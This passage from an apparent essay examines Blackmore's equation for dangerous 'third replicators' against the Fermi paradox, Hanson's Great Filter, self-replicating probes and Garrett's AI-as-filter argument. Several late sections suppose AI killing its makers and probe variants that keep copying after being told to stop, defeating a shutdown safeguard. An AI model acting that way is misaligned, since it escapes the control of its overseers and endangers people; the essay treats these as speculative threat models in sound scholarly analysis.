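8. cooperative technology;
9. radio;
10. space travel.

Dawkins suggests that memes may be a second bomb, but sets the subject aside as too large for the chapter. He expects cooperative technology to lead eventually to radio, and thinks outsiders would probably first notice radio waves leaking from a planet's own communications. This fits our own history better than Blackmore's sequence does. His list also shows how much she includes in fR2. Many-celled bodies and nervous systems lie between her first replicator and her second, and life on Earth took more than three billion years to get from the first to the second. Evolution on a planet could easily stop before the second replicator without anything dangerous having happened.

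### A worked example

Blackmore gives no values for her terms, because she thinks we know far too little to guess most of them. The numbers below are purely illustrative. Suppose that n = 10¹¹, fR1 = fR2 = 0.001, fR3 = 0.1 and L = 0.001. Then:

- 10¹¹ planets × 0.001 = 10⁸ planets where life survives;
- 10⁸ × 0.001 = 10⁵ planets where culture survives;
- 10⁵ × 0.1 = 10⁴ planets where a third replicator survives;
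- 10⁴ × 0.001 = 10 planets that have one now.

Only the first number is supported by much evidence. The galaxy has at least 100 billion stars, and surveys since Blackmore wrote suggest that it has at least one planet per star on average. For a planet that lasts ten billion years, L = 0.001 means that its third replicator persists for ten million years.

In this example the third step fails nine times in ten, and the galaxy still has ten civilizations. If the step never failed there would be a hundred, so a risk this grave for any one planet reduces N only by a factor of ten. To bring N down to 0.1, and make it likely that the galaxy is empty at any given moment, the step would have to fail 999 times in a thousand. Changing L can have a larger effect. If third replicators lasted a thousand years instead of ten million, N would fall from ten to 0.001 with no change in fR3.

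Ten civilizations would also be very hard to find. Shostak describes Project Phoenix, then the most comprehensive radio search of individual stars, which examined somewhat fewer than 1,000 stars in a decade. If ten of the galaxy's 100 billion stars had civilizations, the chance that Phoenix examined at least one of them was about one in ten million. A search a thousand times larger, which Shostak expected in the coming decades, would raise the chance to one in ten thousand. The failure to hear anything so far is therefore very weak evidence about whether new replicators are dangerous.

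### What a small fraction would mean

Suppose somebody did discover that fR3 was 0.1. That still wouldn't tell us how dangerous temes are. The fraction combines the chance that a third replicator arises with the chance that it survives if it does:

fR3 = (chance that R3 arises) × (chance that it then survives)

If R3 arises on every planet with culture but dies out on nine in ten of them, fR3 is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if R3 arises on only one in ten and always survives. The same value can therefore describe a galaxy full of ruined planets or one full of planets where nobody built the machines. A species that destroyed itself with nuclear weapons while its computers were still primitive would also lower fR3, although R3 was not involved.

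A large fraction doesn't necessarily mean safety either. Blackmore suggests that R2 might appear many times on the same planet. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of lasting, a planet with twenty independent attempts would still have an 88 percent chance of at least one success. fR2 would then be high, even though most species that began to copy had failed and perhaps died out.

Another problem is that "survives" in fR3 and "persists" in L can refer to the same disaster. Suppose all 10⁵ planets with culture in the example develop a third replicator. On nine in ten it destroys itself within a thousand years, and on the rest it lasts ten million. We could count the early deaths as failures to survive, which gives fR3 = 0.1 and L = 0.001. Or we could say that R3 started everywhere, set fR3 to 1, and average the short lives into L, which then becomes about 0.0001. Both methods give ten civilizations.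 But combining the lower fR3 with the lower L gives one, because it counts the same deaths twice. It would be simpler to let fR3 measure how often a third replicator starts and leave all later destruction to L.

N also includes planets whose machines have outlived their makers, because L lasts as long as R3 does, provided we are willing to call the machines a civilization. We therefore can't read N as the number of Pandoran species still alive. Only some of Blackmore's six outcomes for R3 would remove a planet from the total. Shostak makes a similar point about Drake's L, using the film *Forbidden Planet*, in which a self-repairing machine keeps working long after its builders have gone.

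### What Blackmore says about the silence

Blackmore made her boldest statement in the TED talk, where she asked why we hadn't heard from anybody out there and answered, "Because every step is dangerous." At the end, she asked whether we would get through the third danger point ourselves and said, "I have no idea." A confident explanation of the silence requires the danger to be nearly always fatal, or one of the earlier steps to be extremely rare, which is hard to reconcile with her uncertainty.

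In the printed chapter, Blackmore is more careful, and she tries to explain the absence of visible colonization instead of signals. She imagines a fourth replicator, R4, in which whole cultures copy themselves onto other planets and compete. She thinks that this "ought to be visible by its effects" but notes that we have seen no evidence of it. She suggests that this is perhaps because creating a new level of replicator is dangerous, as it was at the earlier levels. She concludes that we do not know whether all the transitions are incredibly dangerous, or whether the dangers are small and the cosmos is "teeming with systems we have failed to detect".

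In the opening of the 2007 draft, Blackmore imagines many planets on which a species begins to copy. Some survive the danger point and go on to further steps. With enough planets, there should be survivors to find, so this picture doesn't obviously lead to a silent galaxy.

Blackmore's equation doesn't help explain the absence of colonists, because it has no term for R4. It counts planets that develop their own third replicator and leaves out those settled from elsewhere. Drake's equation has the same limit because, as Shostak notes, it assumes that each civilization arises independently and stays in its home system. A civilization that spread across the galaxy would therefore make the estimate far too low.

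R4 is also a strange place to expect the greatest danger. A replicator confined to one planet can destroy all its hosts, but a culture with copies on a hundred planets could ruin several and survive on the others. If expansion is dangerous, the danger probably comes before the first few colonies can support themselves.

### Shostak's bottleneck

Shostak's argument about survival depends on this kind of dispersal. He thinks a technological species goes through a bottleneck, a period when it has weapons powerful enough to destroy itself but still lives in one small place. He expects ours to last two centuries at most. By then, enough people should live on the Moon and Mars, in the asteroids and in large rotating habitats that no war could kill everyone. He concludes that many species, possibly most, survive this period and might then last around a hundred million years.

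He supports this by citing earlier predictions of disaster. In the 1970s the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner predicted that technological society would last less than a century, mainly because the world's population was growing by more than two percent a year. Growth had fallen to about half that rate by the time Shostak wrote. The slowdown is a good reason to distrust von Hoerner's forecast, but it doesn't show that the other dangers are small.

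A short bottleneck can still kill almost every species that enters it. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 percent a year, about 82 percent of species survive two centuries. At 1 percent a year, 13 percent do, and at 5 percent, fewer than one in 25,000. Shostak's conclusion depends on both the yearly risk and the length of the dangerous period, but he gives much more support for his claim about the length.

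His timetable may also be too optimistic. He recalls that enthusiasts once expected millions of people to live in space habitats by the 1990s, and blames economics and politics for the delay. But those obstacles could easily last another two centuries. And a colony protects a species only if it can survive without supplies from home.

Temes are a harder problem for Shostak's argument than bombs. Colonies in space would depend on computers and would probably exchange software constantly, so a harmful teme could reach many of them without anyone travelling. Shostak doesn't claim to have answered this. He lists machine intelligence, genetic engineering and contact with other civilizations as three developments that could change his forecast unpredictably. His argument therefore works best against the dangers of R2, such as nuclear war, and mostly doesn't address Blackmore's worry about R3.

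If he is right about the rest, though, danger explains much less of the silence. Suppose only 13 percent of species survive the danger, and each survivor lasts a hundred million years. The average lifetime, including the failures, is still about 13 million years. At the Green Bank rate of one new civilization a year, the galaxy would now have about 13 million civilizations. Nearly all would have learned to live away from their home planets. Their average age would be about 50 million years, more than seventy times Hart's estimate of the time needed to cross the galaxy.

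## How the argument compares with the Great Filter

Any one of Shostak's long-lived civilizations could have filled the galaxy, and apparently none did. The economist Robin Hanson coined the term "Great Filter" for whatever makes dead matter so unlikely to lead to a civilization that spreads visibly through space. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later popularized the idea. Blackmore cites neither of them in her chapter, and she does not compare her danger points with the Great Filter.

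### Hanson's nine steps

Hanson (1998) begins *The Great Filter* with reasons to expect life to colonize space. Life on Earth has spread into every place it could live. Only a few members of a species need to try a new habitat, and if they succeed, their descendants fill it, whatever the rest prefer. Hanson expects the same in space, and he expects colonists to change what they settle in ways astronomers would notice, for example by surrounding stars with solar collectors. But astronomers can explain the planets, stars and galaxies they observe with lifeless physical processes.

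He then lists nine steps from a suitable star to a wave of colonization. The right-hand column below adds the closest stage in Blackmore's argument.

| Hanson's step | Closest stage for Blackmore |
|---|---|
| 1. The right star system | Part of fR1 |
| 2. Something that reproduces, such as RNA | R1 begins |
| 3–6. Simple cells, complex cells, sex, many-celled life | R1 evolves, with no new replicator |
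| 7. Tool-using animals with big brains | R2 |
| 8. Where we are now | R3 begins |
| 9. Colonization explosion | R4 |

By Hanson's count, colonists from a billion trillion stars could have reached us, but life around none of them has got to the ninth step. At least one step must therefore be far less likely than it looks. We may have been lucky enough to pass that step already. If it is still ahead, almost every species at our stage fails to spread, and we have no reason to expect to do better. Evidence that the earlier steps were easy would therefore make our prospects look worse.

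In *Where Are They?*, Bostrom (2008) hoped that space probes would find Mars completely sterile. If life began independently on two planets around one star, it has probably begun on millions of others, and the filter is less likely to be at the start. Bacteria would be bad news, and a fossil of something like a vertebrate would be much worse, because it would rule out more of the steps we have already passed as the filter. Hanson had noted that life carried from one planet to the other would be much weaker evidence. For Blackmore, independent Martian life would mean a higher fR1, and her later terms would have to account for more of the silence.

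### Two arguments that start at opposite ends

Blackmore and Hanson both multiply probabilities along a sequence of steps. Hanson starts from the silence, the lack of any sign of aliens, and infers that something must cause it. He doesn't need to know what the cause is, so his argument doesn't depend on memes being a useful idea. Blackmore starts with a cause, the selfishness of replicators, and then asks whether it might explain the silence. If someone detected aliens, Hanson would have to revise his estimate of the filter, but Blackmore could still be right that new replicators are dangerous.

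Hanson and Blackmore also disagree about where the difficulty probably lies. Hanson thinks most of the filter is in the biological evolution of life and intelligence, including steps 3 to 6, which carry no special danger in Blackmore's theory.

Hanson mentions memes once, and his conclusion is nearly the opposite of Blackmore's. He lists "memetic" systems among those that tend, over the long run, to use whatever resources help them reproduce, and he takes this as a reason to expect space colonization. Blackmore starts from the same tendency but worries that replicators will use up the planet before anyone leaves. Both could happen on different planets, but then we ought to notice the ones where copying got as far as space travel.

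### Machines that outlive their makers

This is a serious problem for any attempt to use temes as the Great Filter. The filter has to prevent visible expansion, so killing a civilization's people isn't enough if their machines can expand instead. Hanson counts machine intelligences among the likely colonists. He adds that ecological collapse could be the filter only if it came before a species could outgrow its biology, perhaps through such machines.

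Bostrom thinks that von Neumann probes would do most of the colonizing. These are spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local materials and send them on. According to *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermis Nor a Paradox* (2016), the physicist Frank Tipler extended Hart's argument to such probes in 1980. Hart had mentioned robots in a single sentence.

*Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes* (Barlow, 2012) describes how such a project might work. Each probe carries robots for exploring and mining, and a slow assembler that makes parts for a factory, which then builds more probes. At one percent of the speed of light, a trip of 100 light-years takes 10,000 years, and Barlow allows another 1,000 years for building the next generation. The probes would explore the whole galaxy in about ten million years. He sees no technical need for their makers to survive that long.

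Only two of Blackmore's six outcomes for the third replicator clearly leave a planet silent, and in both the Pandorans and their machines die. Even then, if other life survives, another species might start to copy, and the planet would stay silent only if that species failed too. Machines that outlive the Pandorans would have most of what a von Neumann probe needs. If people and machines coexist or merge, they could send out probes together. Her last outcome, a fourth replicator, is itself colonization.

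To produce silence, temes must also become deadly before machines can maintain themselves and travel. If they become deadly later, the machines are likely to outlive their makers. Blackmore's argument does not explain why temes would nearly always become deadly early enough.

### Could the survivors stay quiet?

The machines may exist without our having noticed them. Steven Dick, a historian of science, argues in his chapter of *Cosmos and Culture* that we may live in a postbiological universe. Many civilizations should be far older than ours, and over such long periods cultural evolution would have replaced biological intelligence with machines. Dick and Lupisella present this as one specific scenario. Such machines wouldn't need a planet like ours, so searches aimed at Earth-like planets could easily miss them.

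*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) surveys several proposed reasons why machines might not expand into space. John Smart, another contributor to the NASA volume, proposes that advanced civilizations turn inward, towards ever denser and more efficient computation. Sergey Popov argued in 2026 that a species which leaves its big decisions to rational AI might lose interest in galactic expansion if its main reasons for expanding were prestige and romance.

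Ivliev accepts Popov's point about prestige but thinks that sending out backups would still be rational. A ten-kilogram probe moving at one percent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large power station produces in half a day. Launching and stopping it would take more energy, but a civilization with industry in space could launch thousands. Ivliev expects such expansion to be quiet, with small probes that use little power and avoid living planets, so we would not see them from a distance. Even so, Ivliev thinks that a single old civilization within reach would probably have left something in or near the Solar System, and concludes that there probably wasn't one. That conclusion depends on searches for small objects on the Moon and among the asteroids, which have barely begun.

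Carl Sagan and William Newman doubted that the probes exist for a different reason, arguing in 1983 that a wise civilization would never build machines that might mutate and consume the galaxy. Barlow answers that exploring every star would take about 4 × 10¹¹ replications, far fewer than the 10¹⁶ or so cell divisions in a human lifetime. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because cells do mutate and many people get cancer. He also suggests a safeguard: the nearest colonies would query Earth every hundred years about whether to continue, and shut the project down after a thousand years without an answer. Probes built this way would stop after their makers died. But every civilization that built probes would have to include the safeguard, and it would have to keep working through every generation of copies.

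Blackmore's own theory makes quiet machines less plausible. Probes that copy themselves with small variations, and that succeed or fail at reaching new stars, are a clear example of a replicator with its own copying machinery. Variants that keep copying after being instructed to stop would leave more copies than those that stop. Error correction could keep the machines restrained if it were good enough to prevent useful variation, but then they would not be evolving, and Blackmore's reason for expecting them to escape control would no longer apply.

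### How strong the filter would have to be

Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that lasting culture has arisen on 10⁵ planets in the galaxy, and that all of these civilizations develop temes. If 99 percent of them destroy themselves, a thousand are left to expand, and at 99.9 percent a hundred are left. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) likewise write in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that 99 percent self-destruction "would do little to resolve the paradox".

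If s is the chance that any one of these civilizations survives to expand, and their fates are independent, then:

chance that none expands = (1 − s)^100,000 ≈ e^(−100,000s)

The expected number of expanding civilizations falls below one only if s is less than one in 100,000. At that value, there is still a 63 percent chance that at least one has expanded. For a 90 percent chance of an empty galaxy, s has to be about one in a million. A danger that most species have a real chance of surviving is therefore much too weak to explain an empty galaxy.

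Several dangers in a row could stop more species than one danger alone. *Fermi and Lotka* (2018) locates the filter in "the statistics of survival in a generally dangerous universe" instead of a single deadly barrier, which resembles Blackmore's series of danger points. Ten independent dangers that each killed a little over two-thirds of the species that reached it would together let through only one in 100,000. But Blackmore has just two danger points left after a lasting R2, the arrivals of R3 and R4. To let through the same fraction, each would have to stop all but about one species in 316.

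Counting other galaxies makes the requirement even stricter. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, modelled waves of self-spreading technology that move between galaxies as the universe expands. If about one galaxy in a million had started a wave travelling at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would have been taken over by now. If every galaxy had 100,000 planets with temes, as in the example, the total would be below half only if fewer than one in a hundred billion of those planets had launched a wave. This assumes that machines can survive journeys of millions of years, which nobody has shown.

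Bostrom thinks a plausible filter would be some technology that nearly every advanced civilization discovers and that nearly always destroys it. He rules out asteroid strikes and huge volcanic eruptions because some civilizations would be lucky enough to escape them. The danger Blackmore describes could be widespread enough to qualify, because if new replicators follow a general law, every species that copies would face it, however different its biology. This is the best case for treating temes as a filter. It still needs a reason why the danger is almost always fatal, and the comparison with parasites suggests that it isn't, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts.

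### Garrett's version, with artificial intelligence

The suggestion that AI might be the filter is older than Hanson's essay. When someone raised it on a mailing list, Hanson replied that a filter ahead of us would leave humanity only a one in 10²⁰ chance of starting a wave of colonization, which he called terrifying (*Re: The Great Filter*, 1996).

The astronomer Michael Garrett has since developed the idea in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024). He assumes that other technical civilizations arise in our galaxy and that all of them develop AI early on. He expects AI to advance much faster than space travel, because software faces far fewer physical constraints than rockets and life support do. A species would therefore develop superintelligent AI while still living on one planet. It might die out in a war that AI had made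 faster and harder to control, or the AI might kill it deliberately.

Garrett puts the lifetime of a communicating civilization at 100 to 200 years. With optimistic values for the other terms, Drake's equation becomes N ≈ 0.01 × L, which gives one or two civilizations in the galaxy at a time. That would explain why radio searches have found nothing.

It doesn't explain the lack of colonists nearly as well. The same values imply one new civilization every hundred years. Over ten billion years, that rate would have produced about a hundred million civilizations, and virtually all of them must have failed to spread. The war Garrett describes could destroy the machines along with their makers, leaving nothing to colonize the galaxy. But a superintelligent AI that killed its makers would survive them, and Garrett observes that a postbiological civilization would be especially well suited to exploring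 space. He treats the absence of galaxy-wide civilizations as support for an early filter, but doesn't explain why the surviving machines didn't spread.

Ivliev agrees that AI may destroy many civilizations but thinks Garrett puts the threshold too early. In Ivliev's view, the decisive step is industry that can run and extend itself away from the home planet. Few civilizations may reach it, but those that do would have little reason not to send probes. Blackmore's strict test for temes, that they could carry on if all the Pandorans died, is close to this threshold. On both accounts, a civilization seems most at risk of ending silently before its machines become self-sufficient.

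### What our own survival can tell us

Blackmore suggests that we may have been lucky to reach the third replicator. It is hard to tell how lucky. Whether nine in ten species survive the arrival of memes or only one in a million does, everyone who wonders about the odds belongs to a species that survived. Bostrom calls this an observation selection effect. Because of it, our survival by itself gives us little reason to think that the danger was small.

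Even the time that past steps took can mislead us about how hard they were. Hanson imagines someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error, where the locks would usually take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. In the rare attempts where all five open in time, the last three take on average 0.20, 0.24 and 0.24 hours. The hardest lock takes no longer than one that is ten times easier, because the attempts in which it took longer ran out of time. Similarly, an evolutionary step that took our ancestors only a few million years could still have been very unlikely.

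Fossils of other species offer a way around part of this problem. If acquiring memes usually kills off a species, Earth should have traces of relatives that started to imitate one another and died out as a result, and we can look for those traces whether or not our own line was lucky. Blackmore's speculation about Neanderthals therefore matters to her case, although the evidence so far doesn't support it.

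Philosophers also disagree about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, we should favour theories that imply more observers like us. This makes the past steps look easier, so the filter is more likely to lie in our future. Katja Grace drew this conclusion in 2010, but argued that AI was an unlikely filter because an AI that defeated its makers would probably itself spread visibly.

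The silence may be partly a selection effect too. In Kipping's model, a galaxy stops producing observers once a wave reaches it, so observers must find themselves in a galaxy that no wave has reached. Centauri Dreams reports that he still finds the emptiness puzzling, because the chance of a star starting a wave would have to be around 10⁻²⁰ per billion years to fit our observations, and he sees no explanation for so small a number. He also accepts that the answer depends on which theory of anthropic reasoning is right, which is unsettled.

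### Is there anything left for a late filter to explain?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord think the Fermi paradox comes largely from a mistake about averages. In their simplest example, nine factors each have a value between 0 and 0.2. Using 0.1 for all of them gives a one-in-a-billion chance of intelligent life at each star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have a hundred civilizations on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 10⁻⁴⁴. But if each factor is equally likely to be anywhere in the range, the galaxy is empty about 21 percent of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make the product tiny.

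The blog Slate Star Codex explained this with a coin flip. If heads means ten billion civilizations and tails means none, the average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find an empty sky.

When Sandberg and colleagues applied this to the Drake equation, with their own estimates of what scientists know, the average number of civilizations in the galaxy was 27 million. But they found a 52 percent chance that we are alone in it, before taking the silence into account. Adding the apparent absence of settlers raised that chance to 99.6 percent. It also drastically lowered their estimate of how often life begins, but hardly changed their estimate of how long civilizations last. They concluded that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

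This removes the need for a filter ahead of us, though there might be one anyway. Temes could be deadly even if almost nobody in the galaxy lives long enough to build them, or if there is nobody else. The result depends heavily on how uncertain we are about the origin of life, and Sandberg and colleagues allow for a range of many tens of orders of magnitude. They say their conclusion could change if the uncertainty about all the past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. Finding that life arose independently on Mars might start to narrow that uncertainty, so their argument doesn't rule out Bostrom's worry.

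Biologists and astronomers have also questioned how unlikely the later steps were. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that intelligent life probably needs several "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. Mills and colleagues (2024) use the history of Earth's surface to challenge this in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances* in 2025. They argue that complex life may have appeared late because it had to wait for conditions such as enough oxygen, and then evolved fairly readily. Hanson had already allowed that large complex cells might have been waiting for oxygen. Mills and colleagues conclude that something like us was more likely than Carter's model implies, without claiming that humans were inevitable.

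They also doubt that a step must be improbable because it happened only once. The first group to succeed may prevent others from trying, or the others may have died out and left no trace. Blackmore similarly suggests that DNA may have driven out rival replicators, and that if two species began to acquire culture at once, one might displace the other. These possibilities weaken one of Bostrom's main tests for a filter in our past, which is that the step should have happened only once.

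If Mills and colleagues are right, a filter ahead of us is more plausible, and so is the idea that Blackmore's dangers are part of it. But they have not shown that life starts easily. If it almost never does, the galaxy would be just as quiet even if every species that built temes coexisted safely with them.
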